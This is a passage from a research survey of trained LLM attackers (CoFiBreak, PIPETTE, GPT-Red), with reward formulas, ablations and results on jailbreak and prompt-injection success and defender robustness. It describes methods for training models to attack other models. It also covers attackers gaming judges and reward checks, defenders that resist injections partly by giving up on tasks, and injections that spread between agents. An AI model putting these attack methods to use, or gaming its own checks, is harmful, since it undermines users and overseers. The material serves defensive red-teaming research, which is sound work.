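Suppose a group has six attacks, each using a single strategy. Attacks 1 to 3 use strategy D, and the judge gives each a score of 0.9. Attack 4 uses strategy E and scores 0.6. Attacks 5 and 6 score 0. Three of the four attacks above the threshold use D and one uses E, so the strategy reward is −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29 for each D attack and −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39 for the E attack.

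Suppose also that attacks 1 and 2 are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.95 after goal removal. Attack 3's closest match has a similarity of 0.5, and attack 4's has 0.3. Leaving out the comparison with earlier steps, the weighted advantages are:

| Attack | Strategy | Judge's score | From success | From strategy | From distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0.9 | +0.87 | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.26 |
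| 2 | D | 0.9 | +0.87 | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.26 |
| 3 | D | 0.9 | +0.87 | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.59 |
| 4 | E | 0.6 | +0.12 | +1.21 | +0.28 | +1.61 |
| 5 | D | 0 | −1.36 | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |
| 6 | F | 0 | −1.36 | 0 | 0 | −1.36 |

If training rewarded only success, it would favor attacks 1 to 3 and almost ignore attack 4. With the diversity rewards, attack 4 gets about six times the advantage of either near-copy. Attack 6 is the only one to use strategy F, but it gets no reward for this because it failed.

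A small error by the judge near the threshold can change whether training encourages or discourages an attack. If attack 4 scored 0.46, its total would still be about +1.32, the highest in the group. At 0.45, it would earn no diversity reward and its total would be −0.19.

Other attackers have similar conditions. *MJ* (2026) adds an optional diversity bonus only for attacks whose reward reaches a threshold. *PIPETTE* multiplies its reward for new strategies by attack success, so broken text can't earn it. CoFiBreak's threshold applies to each attack, whereas DiveR-CT's requirement covered only the average score.

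However, these rewards don't help CoFiBreak find a first success, because all the diversity advantages are zero when fewer than two attacks in a group pass the threshold. At the 0.5 percent success rate of the worked example, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of 28 attacks would have two or more successes. CoFiBreak therefore needs a target that it can already beat fairly often, although it can still learn from its graded success score when attacks fall short.

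### Removing one part at a time

Song and colleagues trained versions of CoFiBreak that each lacked one part and tested them on 30 HarmBench goals, with five attempts at each. Diversity here is the embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, without goal removal.

| Version | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
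| No distance rewards | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| No goal removal | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |
| No success threshold | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

The threshold affected success the most. Without it, diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but first-try success fell by 25 percentage points. The diversity score also covers failed attacks, so some of the extra diversity was probably useless. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6 gave success rates of 62.7 and 56.7 percent, so having a threshold seems to matter more than its exact value.

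Without goal removal, success rose slightly and diversity fell. The drop in diversity is fairly good evidence that goal removal helps, because it appears even on a measure that doesn't remove the goals. The rise in success was six attacks out of 150 and could easily be chance.

The distance rewards improved measured diversity more than the strategy reward did, which is expected because diversity was measured by distance. A strategy reward might not be enough, though. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of strategy families became more even during training, but attacks from the same family on the same goal became more alike, with their average distance falling from 0.208 to 0.130.

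Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. With 150 attempts per version, a difference in first-try success has a margin of error of about 11 points if the attempts are independent, not counting variation between training runs. Success was 66.7 percent with 7 strategies on the list, 59.3 percent with 10 and 70.7 percent with 20, which looks like chance. Replacing embedding distance with a measure of shared word sequences gave 60.7 percent success and a diversity of 0.260, which is hard to distinguish from the full method. The full method's threshold had the highest success rate of the four tested, but if the researchers chose it using these 30 goals, its lead is partly a result of that choice.

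The same weights may not suit every attacker. A version based on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 78 percent of the time, more often than the Llama version, but its diversity was only 0.193.

### A comparison of attackers in 2026

Song and colleagues compared CoFiBreak with nine other methods, six of which are in the table. They include Crescendo, which prompts an untrained model to attack over several messages, and TROJail, which trains a model to do so. Each pair of percentages gives ASR@1 and ASR@10. The diversity scores measure how much attacks differ across all goals after goal removal.

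| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | Claude Opus 4.6, HarmBench | Diversity, AdvBench | Diversity, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 63.7 / 93.8% | 69.2 / 95.0% | 0.0 / 3.1% | 0.004 | 0.089 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 16.2 / 72.7% | 21.4 / 62.9% | 1.9 / 11.3% | 0.193 | 0.320 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 33.5 / 86.3% | 22.0 / 68.6% | 7.5 / 22.0% | 0.243 | 0.343 |
| Crescendo | 35.2 / 85.8% | 34.0 / 74.2% | 10.7 / 40.9% | 0.259 | 0.316 |
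| TROJail | 44.8 / 65.8% | 61.6 / 80.5% | 2.5 / 15.1% | 0.340 | 0.366 |
| SEMA | 77.2 / 97.1% | 70.6 / 98.1% | 6.3 / 24.5% | 0.174 | 0.197 |
| CoFiBreak | 82.7 / 98.8% | 68.6 / 98.1% | 13.2 / 52.8% | 0.363 | 0.363 |

CoFiBreak trained on 416 of the 520 AdvBench goals it was tested on, so HarmBench is the fairer test. On HarmBench, CoFiBreak succeeded about as often as SEMA on the model both had trained against, and its diversity score was 1.8 times SEMA's. TROJail's attacks were just as varied as CoFiBreak's but succeeded less often, though its attacker was a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters.

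The variety seems to have helped against new targets. On HarmBench, CoFiBreak's ASR@10 was about twice SEMA's on Claude Opus 4.6 and one and a half times SEMA's on GPT-5-mini, although SEMA did better on GPT-5-mini with AdvBench goals. The test replayed each conversation without changes, which puts Crescendo at a disadvantage because it normally adapts to the target's replies. Crescendo also uses about 26,500 tokens per attack, compared with CoFiBreak's 666.

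SEMA, the strongest earlier method in this comparison, may not be the strongest available. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker that does adapt to replies. On HarmBench, their attacker beat a SEMA attacker of the same size by 9 to 10.5 points on three targets that theirs had not trained against. With AdvBench goals, SEMA did better on two of those three targets.

Jailbreak-R1's first-try rate of 21.4 percent on HarmBench is again far below the 58.5 percent that Guo and colleagues reported on the similar Llama 3 8B. SEMA also reports 21.4 percent, but it shares several researchers with the CoFiBreak paper, so this may not be a separate measurement.

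Extra attempts again helped Jailbreak-R1 a great deal on AdvBench, where it succeeded 16.2 percent of the time on the first try but achieved 72.7 percent of goals within ten. Yet its diversity ranked eighth of the ten methods there, compared with fourth on HarmBench, so a diversity ranking can depend heavily on the choice of goals even after goal removal.

### Counting strategies that work

Song and colleagues also counted strategies directly. They had a language model label each message in the successful HarmBench attacks, using a dictionary of 397 narrow strategies that played no part in training. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show new strategies, so they compared the methods at equal numbers of successes, averaging over 80 random orderings. At SEMA's number of successes, CoFiBreak had used 1.9 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times on Claude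 Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This is better evidence of varied strategies than embedding distance is, but the ratios probably overstate the difference because the count treats similar dictionary entries as separate strategies. CoFiBreak also showed about 15 percent more strategies per conversation than SEMA, but that gap shrank to about 6 percent when the researchers merged the dictionary into seven groups.

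A label records that a strategy appears in an attack, not that it made the attack work. Song and colleagues deliberately let the attacker earn the strategy reward by adding a neglected strategy to one message while keeping the strategy that already works. An attacker could therefore rely on the same strategy every time and add others that don't help, much as RL-Hammer's attacker added irrelevant questions. The paper's four complete examples of successful attacks on new targets have different goals, but three begin their second message with the same five words, which suggests some repetition of this kind.

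The fixed list of seven strategies also limits what the coarse reward can encourage. If the attacker invents a strategy that isn't on the list, the labeling model must either label it as one of the seven or leave it out. Only the distance rewards could then favor it, and they don't distinguish new strategies from new personas. Song and colleagues acknowledge that new strategies can't be added to the list during training. They suggest grouping attacks into strategies automatically as training proceeds, but warn that this might make training unstable.

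## PIPETTE: what repetitive attacks cost the defender

One strategy that keeps working is enough to show that a defense can fail. A developer who wants to train the target on the attacks needs more than one, because a model trained on thousands of versions of the same strategy may learn to resist only that strategy. The success rate doesn't show whether the attacks are varied. In Tava's three runs, first-try success against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points while the variety of the attacks fell by more than a third.

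The November 2026 paper *PIPETTE* measures how much worse a model defends against prompt injection when the attacks it trained on are repetitive. The researchers collected attacks from different trained attackers and trained a separate copy of the same model, which they call the defender, on each collection. They then attacked the copies with methods not used in training.

### More successes, a weaker defender

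The researchers first compared PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attackers trained on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. Each pair combines a user's task with an injected one. The researchers kept every injection that worked at any point in training. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 percent of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39 percent.

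They then trained copies of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding each for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. They tested the copies on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks. ChatInject is a fixed set of injections, while TAP and a genetic search each try up to about 250 injections per pair. The strongest attack succeeded against the PISmith-trained defender on 19 of the 40 pairs (47.5 percent) and against the RL-Hammer-trained one on 11 (27.5 percent).

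The table gives the same worst-case rate for every condition, including PIPETTE-Red, the paper's own attacker. "Supervised" means the defender learned to copy the actions the original model takes when there is no injection.

| Target | Attacker | Pairs broken in training | Injections collected | Defender broken, RL | Defender broken, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
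| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE-Red | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection was larger and covered twice as many task pairs on Qwen3-4B, so a shortage of examples can't explain its weaker defender. But the gap between 19 and 11 pairs is uncertain, at 20 percentage points give or take about 21 if we treat the two results as independent samples. The order reversed under supervised training, though only by one pair, and the differences on Llama were one or two pairs. The researchers also chose the 40 pairs from those on which fixed attacks had worked against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often a defender would fail on ordinary tasks.

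The defender's training method mattered more than the choice between these two attackers. On PISmith's attacks, switching from reinforcement learning to supervised training cut the worst-case rate from 47.5 to 12.5 percent. The switch also made the model less useful. Of 97 ordinary tasks with no injection, the original Qwen3-4B completed 60. The PISmith-trained defender completed 59 after reinforcement learning and 52 after supervised training.

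The RL-Hammer-trained defender completed only 53 of the 97 tasks after reinforcement learning. A model that gives up more easily is harder to hijack, so part of this defender's advantage in the main comparison may have come from giving up on tasks.

*Active Attacks* ran a similar test outside prompt injection and kept the number of attacks equal. The researchers fine-tuned each target on 1,024 prompts from one attacker, then tested it on attacks from every attacker. Averaged over four targets, models trained on REINFORCE's attacks resisted attacks 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for PPO with novelty rewards, 91.0 percent for the plain GFlowNet and 99.7 percent for the paper's own method.

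They also used attacks found on a small Qwen model to fine-tune larger models. Llama-3.3-70B resisted 66.6 percent of attacks after training on REINFORCE's prompts, but 71.8 percent after training on prompts from an attacker that used no reinforcement learning and had found few effective ones. Together, the two papers are fairly good evidence that an attacker's success rate is a poor guide to the value of its attacks as training data. *PIPETTE*'s comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer would be weak evidence by itself.

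### Estimating which strategies an attacker has found

PIPETTE hypothesizes that PISmith's extra successes came from applying the same few strategies to more tasks, since neither Yin and colleagues' entropy bonus nor Wen and colleagues' diversity rewards distinguish a new strategy from new wording for an old one.

To settle the question, the researchers had a small language model explain how each successful injection redirects the target, leaving out the particular task. They compared these explanations rather than whole injections, whose embeddings largely reflect task details such as names and account numbers, much as goals dominated the embeddings in CoFiBreak. An injection that combines two strategies gets two explanations.

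An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix *X*. A method called dictionary learning then looks for 32 reusable components, the columns of *D*, by solving

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{2}\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1}$$

where Γ records how much of each component goes into each explanation. No column of *D* may have a length above 1. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the explanations from the components. The second, with weight α, discourages using many components at once. Explanations that repeat one another can therefore share a component, and one that mixes two strategies can draw on two. Another prompt to the small language model gives each component a name and a description, based on the explanations that contribute most to it.

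To score a new injection, the program finds the components that best rebuild its explanation and shows the descriptions of the top five to a larger model, the grader. The grader rates from 1 to 5 how completely these descriptions account for the injection. This rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score, which is 1 if the dictionary already covers the injection and 0 if it covers little or none of it.

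The researchers sorted each attacker's successful injections by when the attacker found them. At nine points, 25 training steps apart, they built a dictionary from the injections found by then and used it to score the ChatInject injections. The scores should rise if the attacker keeps discovering strategies that ChatInject also uses. RL-Hammer's scores leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two points. PIPETTE-Red's eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

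PISmith's falling scores show a flaw in the measure, because a growing collection can't lose a strategy. *PIPETTE* suggests that a dictionary with only 32 components may leave out a rare strategy when repeated ones make up most of the data. If so, the score reflects which strategies are common in the collection more than which ones it contains. That may still be useful, since a defender also trains on common strategies more often.

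The grading rules also give little credit for partial matches. Suppose an injection has two critical parts, which count double, and one minor part. If the dictionary covers one critical part and the minor one, it covers three fifths of the total weight, which earns a rating of 2. The grader then subtracts a point because a critical part is missing, so the final score is 0, the same as for a completely new strategy.

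Nobody has checked the grader against human labels, and ChatInject is only one family of attacks. The plateau is therefore reasonable evidence that the two attackers stopped finding strategies relevant to ChatInject, but it doesn't measure how many strategies they found in total. The paper doesn't claim that low coverage is the only reason for the weaker defenders.

### Rewarding successes the dictionary can't explain

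PIPETTE-Red turns the score into a reward for the attacker:

$$R_{\text{cov}}=s\,\big(1-\mathrm{ES}(D,y)\big)$$

where *s* is 1 if attack *y* succeeds and 0 otherwise, and ES is its explainability score.

The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping earlier records and adding successful strategies that scored below 0.5. The dictionary can gain new strategies during training, unlike CoFiBreak's fixed list. The attacker could repeat one new strategy forever if the dictionary never changed, or return to old strategies if it held only recent attacks.

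The program standardizes the success and coverage rewards separately within each group, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. It also uses a small format reward and PISmith's entropy bonus. Suppose three of six attacks succeed, two with a fully known strategy and one with a new one. Without the format reward and a final rescaling, the new strategy gets an advantage of +2.12, each repeat gets +0.78 and each failure gets −1.22. Successful repeats are still rewarded, but much less than new strategies.

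When only one attack in a group succeeds, standardizing removes most of the coverage reward's information, as it does with Jailbreak-R1's variety reward. Under the grading rules, a mostly familiar attack can also earn the full coverage reward by adding one new critical part, even if that part doesn't help the attack succeed.

The defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks had the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings in the table, but the coverage reward may not be the only reason. PIPETTE-Red trained on 12 task pairs per step with six attempts at each, while the other two attackers trained on four pairs with 16 or 32 attempts at each. Over 250 steps, it visited each pair more than five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the others. It also began with supervised training on some weaker known injections. Either difference could have broadened its collection of attacks.

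### Testing the coverage reward separately

*PIPETTE*'s ablation removes parts of the defender's training but not the attacker's coverage reward. The closest test is in the same researchers' June paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained RL-Hammer with and without an earlier version of the reward. They then divided each run into five phases of 50 steps, trained a new defender on the attacks from each phase, and tested it on ChatInject.

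| Version | Explainability, first → last phase | Defender broken, first → last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Without coverage reward | 0.797 → 0.860 | 20% → 25% |
| With coverage reward | 0.777 → 0.659 | 50% → 20% |

Here the attacker's own injections were scored against a fixed dictionary of known strategies, so a falling score means the attacker moved away from those strategies. The reward had the intended effect on the attacks, but its benefit to the defender is much less certain. With the reward, the first defender was 30 percentage points worse than without it, and the last was only five points better. Most of the improvement with the reward was recovery from that bad start, and one run of each version can't show whether the start was due to chance.

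In the same paper, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks plus RL-Hammer's, which were concentrated on two templates. After this training, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. They conclude that the training failed to improve robustness to unseen strategies, but the average success rate across five unseen families fell from 33.3 to 19.6 percent. Training on repetitive attacks therefore helped overall, though it left some weaknesses open and may have made one slightly worse.

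### Keeping the defender useful

A jailbreak defender can often refuse the whole request, but a prompt-injection defender has to ignore the injected instruction while still using the web page or email around it. With a single pass-or-fail reward, a defender that stops halfway through a task scores the same as one that obeys the attacker, so training doesn't directly show it which mistake it made.

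PIPETTE-Blue, the defender's half of the method, adds two rewards. The first is for reasoning before each action about whether the latest data tries to redirect the model and whether the planned action serves the user's task. The second scores individual tokens by asking how likely the model would be to write each one under two different instructions:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid \text{told to follow it})}$$

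Both probabilities also depend on the task so far and the tokens before *y<sub>j</sub>*. A positive score means the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's. The program subtracts the batch average from this score and limits extreme values, then adds the result to the defender's advantage.

The researchers trained three versions on PIPETTE-Red's attacks and tested them on Qwen3-4B.

| Defender | ChatInject success | User tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
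|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With reasoning | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With reasoning and token reward | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on these attacks produced nearly all of the gain in robustness. Reasoning mainly helped the model finish the user's task under attack. With the token reward, the model completed four more of the 97 ordinary tasks, which is stronger evidence that PIPETTE preserves usefulness than that it improves it.

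The full method also worked well on larger models. The next table gives success rates for the genetic search, the stronger of the two against every model tested. The earlier defense is Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen. The GPT-OSS model's developer had already trained it to prioritize trusted instructions, so its undefended result includes that protection.

| Target | Undefended | Earlier defense | PIPETTE | Ordinary tasks, undefended | Ordinary tasks, PIPETTE |
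|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | none added | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE reduced the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed under attack from 97.5 to 90.0 percent in the genetic-search test. These tests again used only 40 task pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

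The final tests also didn't include training a new attacker against the finished defender. He and colleagues did this for their earlier version, using RL-Hammer, PISmith and AutoInject as well as three search methods. None of the six attacks succeeded on more than 10 percent of the 40 pairs for either target.

PIPETTE collects attacks only once, from the original model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear after the defender is trained. A second round is the obvious next step, but the researchers expect rare rewards to hinder it. The searches seldom beat the trained defender even with about 250 attempts per pair, so a new attacker might have too few successes to start learning.

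## GPT-Red: training against many defenders at once

GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, learns at the same time as its defenders, so it avoids PIPETTE's problem of starting a second round against an already robust defender. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, and they know of no larger published safety training run. They also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep following instructions and reporting honestly.

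### One round of self-play

In self-play, a model learns by competing against opponents that are also learning. At the start of each round, the program draws a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker. The tasks, such as researching a question online or editing code, mostly come from the ordinary training of production models, so OpenAI gets a wide range of settings without writing each one for red teaming.

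The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the file or tool response that it may change. It tests drafts on the defender and then submits one attack. The program discards the practice runs, inserts the submitted attack and lets the defender continue from there. In the prompt-injection tasks, the attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the injected goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores that goal and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the injection but fails the task, neither model earns a reward. Training then updates both models.

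### Practice queries in place of example attacks

Wallace and colleagues do not describe a cold start on example attacks, but GPT-5.5 already had considerable knowledge of attacks. They tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. With a single attack and no practice, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the human competitors had. Its original training data probably also included descriptions of published attacks, so GPT-Red may have had some examples to draw on.

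The attacker learns about the particular defender through practice queries. After each draft, it can often see the defender's full response, the probability the defender gave to each token, and feedback from a judge. It can then edit the draft, or write a program that tests many variants at once. The token probabilities can show that a failed draft came close. This information resembles partial credit, but it adds nothing to the attacker's reward. Attack X from the earlier example, which always worked on a weakened target and never on the real one, would have no advantage here.

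Practice can also make rewards more frequent. Suppose a single draft works 0.5 percent of the time, as in the worked example, and the attacker may test 50 drafts before submitting. If the drafts are independent and one that works will work again, 22 percent of attempts end in success. With GRPO and groups of six, the share of groups containing both successes and failures would rise from 3 to 78 percent. (Wallace and colleagues don't name their algorithm.)

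But those six attempts use 300 queries, and 300 unpracticed attacks would produce about as many successes. Practice has to bring some further benefit to justify the extra queries. It can help because later drafts can improve on earlier ones, and because the reward reinforces the whole search, so the attacker can learn how to test and revise.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether later drafts improve. They gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in sequence, where it saw each result before writing the next draft. The attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and it had to make a GPT-5-series model break its rules. More queries helped in both conditions, but the attacker succeeded in more test cases when it worked in sequence, especially when it had many queries. Since no training took place,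 the difference comes from the feedback.

Training also helped. On the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both used the same number of practice queries, and it also tended to make more queries. In another test, both models attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, with three runs each. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy tasks, then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This is consistent with training helping most where success is rare, although ten tasks is a small sample.

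OpenAI reported on July 15, 2026, that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the competition scenarios, compared with 13 percent for humans. Part of that gap comes from the practice queries, since GPT-5.5 also did far better with them than without. The paper cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

It is harder to tell whether training taught GPT-Red strategies that GPT-5.5 lacked. Simple attacks dominated early in training, and some more complex classes appeared only later. An early version of GPT-Red found one of these complex classes before the researchers knew of it, though another group discovered it independently at about the same time. But a strategy that first appears late in training could have been very rare at the start, like strategy C but less rare. Wallace and colleagues also don't report training a weaker starting model or training without practice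 queries, so their results don't show how much the starting model's strength and the practice queries each contributed.

### Keeping success within reach

A fixed target stays equally hard to beat throughout training. A defender that trains alongside the attacker starts out easier to beat and becomes harder only as it learns from successful attacks. When it learns to resist one strategy, the attacker's success rate falls, but other strategies may still work often enough to provide rewards. *Active Attacks* did something similar by retraining its target between rounds, but it also reset the attacker each time, whereas GPT-Red keeps what it has learned.

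To study this process, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments with the helpful-only attacker and a small GPT-5-series defender. During training, the attacker's success rate against one defender repeatedly dipped and then recovered. They matched the dips to moments when the defender had learned to resist a strategy, after which the attacker switched to another.

A curve like this could also appear if the two models were repeating the same strategies, with the attacker returning to old ones once the defender had forgotten them. To check, the researchers saved copies of both models throughout training and played them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every copy of the defender. An attacker that was only repeating old strategies would have done well against some copies and badly against others.

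The defender also benefited. Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against an untrained attacker, an untrained attacker with practice queries, and a self-play attacker. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on direct prompt injections that none of the defenders had trained on.

The algorithm doesn't guarantee that the attacker and defender stay evenly matched. If the defender became much stronger, nearly every attack would fail and the attacker would again have almost nothing to learn from. GPT-Red has some protection against this because it also trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5, some of which are easier to beat. RL-Hammer mixes easy and hard targets for the same reason, but it scores each attack on all of them together. GPT-Red faces one defender at a time, so it can use a different attack on each.

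### Defenders with different weaknesses

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the defender was learning too. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker, and report that those attackers were effective mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more likely to collapse. They describe both findings in a few sentences without publishing the results, so we can't tell how many runs collapsed or how badly.

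The findings fit the worked example. An attacker loses nothing by repeating strategy A against a defender that never changes, but if the defender learns, A earns less reward the more the attacker uses it. Novelty rewards also discourage repetition, but RL-Hammer's attacker could satisfy them by rewording one strategy. Rewording may work against a defender that has only memorized particular texts, but it doesn't help against one that has learned to resist the strategy itself.

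When a defender learns to resist A, the attacker can still get stuck because it has almost forgotten B, as in the worked example. Training against a second defender that resists A but not B rewards the attacker for continuing to use B.

Practice queries can also give the attacker a reason to keep more than one strategy. Suppose strategy A works 90 percent of the time on the first defender and never on the second, while strategy B does the reverse. If the attacker faces each defender equally often and can't tell them apart, it succeeds 45 percent of the time with A, B or any mixture, so it gains nothing from keeping both. If a few queries reveal which defender it is facing, it can succeed 90 percent of the time, but only by keeping both. A third strategy that worked 95 percent of the time on both defenders would make A and B unnecessary, and the attacker would probably collapse to a single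 strategy again. This may be why Wallace and colleagues found it especially useful to include defenders that are highly robust to different types of attack.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, models that did not change during training. They then took the attacks that had succeeded against each defender and tried them on the other eight, where they did not always work. They conclude that the attacker had learned to examine each opponent and tailor its strategy. Because the defenders were frozen, the variety in the attacks can't have been caused by defenders adapting.

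The test is weaker evidence about strategies than about attacks. An attacker that refines its drafts by querying one defender may end up with wording that suits only that defender, even if it uses the same strategy against all nine. Labeling the strategies, as CoFiBreak and PIPETTE do, would show whether the strategies differ or only the wording does. Training against a population also encourages variety mainly *between* defenders. An attacker could learn nine strategies, one for each defender, and the developer of any one model would still learn of only one weakness.

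Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of attacks against a single defender by reading them. They found strong diversity even within the same environment, but give no diversity score or count of strategies. They also found that GPT-Red follows suggestions about which strategy to use, so a tester can ask for variety directly.

OpenAI's benchmark for direct injections suggests that narrow attackers remained common there. Three of the benchmark's six sets of attacks come from training runs in which the attacker specialized in one type of attack. The paper doesn't explain whether the researchers intended this or the attackers collapsed. Either way, combining several attackers gave the benchmark part of its variety, and it is also the simplest remedy for RL-Hammer's repetition.

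### Checking that attacks are legitimate

The more computation an attacker gets, the more likely it is to find flaws in its reward. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, not the user's instructions. Programs and language models check each attack against these limits, and sometimes against others such as a maximum length or a required data format. An attack that breaks the rules earns zero reward, even if it works. When the attacker replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts the defender needs for the user's task.

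For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, so a partial success earns partial credit. Two filters limit cheating. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, because the reply would give the user no new information. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

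Wallace and colleagues examined these checks by hand and judged them highly effective, but they don't report an error rate, and their examples show that some gaming got through. In the direct-injection tasks, a program decides whether the defender broke a rule, and attackers commonly won by exploiting ambiguities in the rule or the program. Even an exact, automatic judge can therefore reward the wrong thing, and a defender trained on such cases may learn the program's quirks along with real robustness.

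### What happened to OpenAI's models

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. To test whether this training generalized, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. They reported in their July 2026 paper that GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test, and 89 percent in the best one. It also resisted every human-written attack from the 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

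On one class of direct injection, robustness rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red may not account for all of that improvement, since the two models differ in many other ways. Earlier versions of the attacker also helped train the models in between, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The smaller self-play experiments are better evidence of cause because only the attacker differed between runs.

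A model can also become harder to attack by losing capabilities or refusing more requests. OpenAI reports in the announcement that GPT-5.6's general capabilities were unaffected and that it tested the model for unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI has continued the approach with later models. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted in OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red. The GPT-6 Astra results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna results come from 鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*.

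| Model | Results published | Direct injections resisted | Indirect injections resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July–September 2026 | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 99.79% | 95.80% |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often when they reach an agent through tools and outside content. These indirect attacks are more serious because the victim is a user who did nothing wrong. GPT-6 Luna, which serves ChatGPT's free users, failed on about 4 percent of indirect attacks, 20 times Astra's rate.

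An average failure rate can also hide a strategy that still works. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but GPT-5.6 failed on about 4 percent of the attacks in the class mentioned above. The tests differ, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, so outside attackers are a harder test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is roughly a threefold reduction, whereas Astra's failures on GPT-Red's indirect attacks fell about 18-fold. The robustness carries over to other attackers, but apparently not fully.

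A newly trained attacker can do even better. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained on a sequence of targets often beat GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts. OpenAI's headline figures are for Sol, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a low success rate depends on the attacker.

GPT-Red was still finding new threats in September. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), it found injections that spread between agents in simulation, and OpenAI plans to train future models against them.

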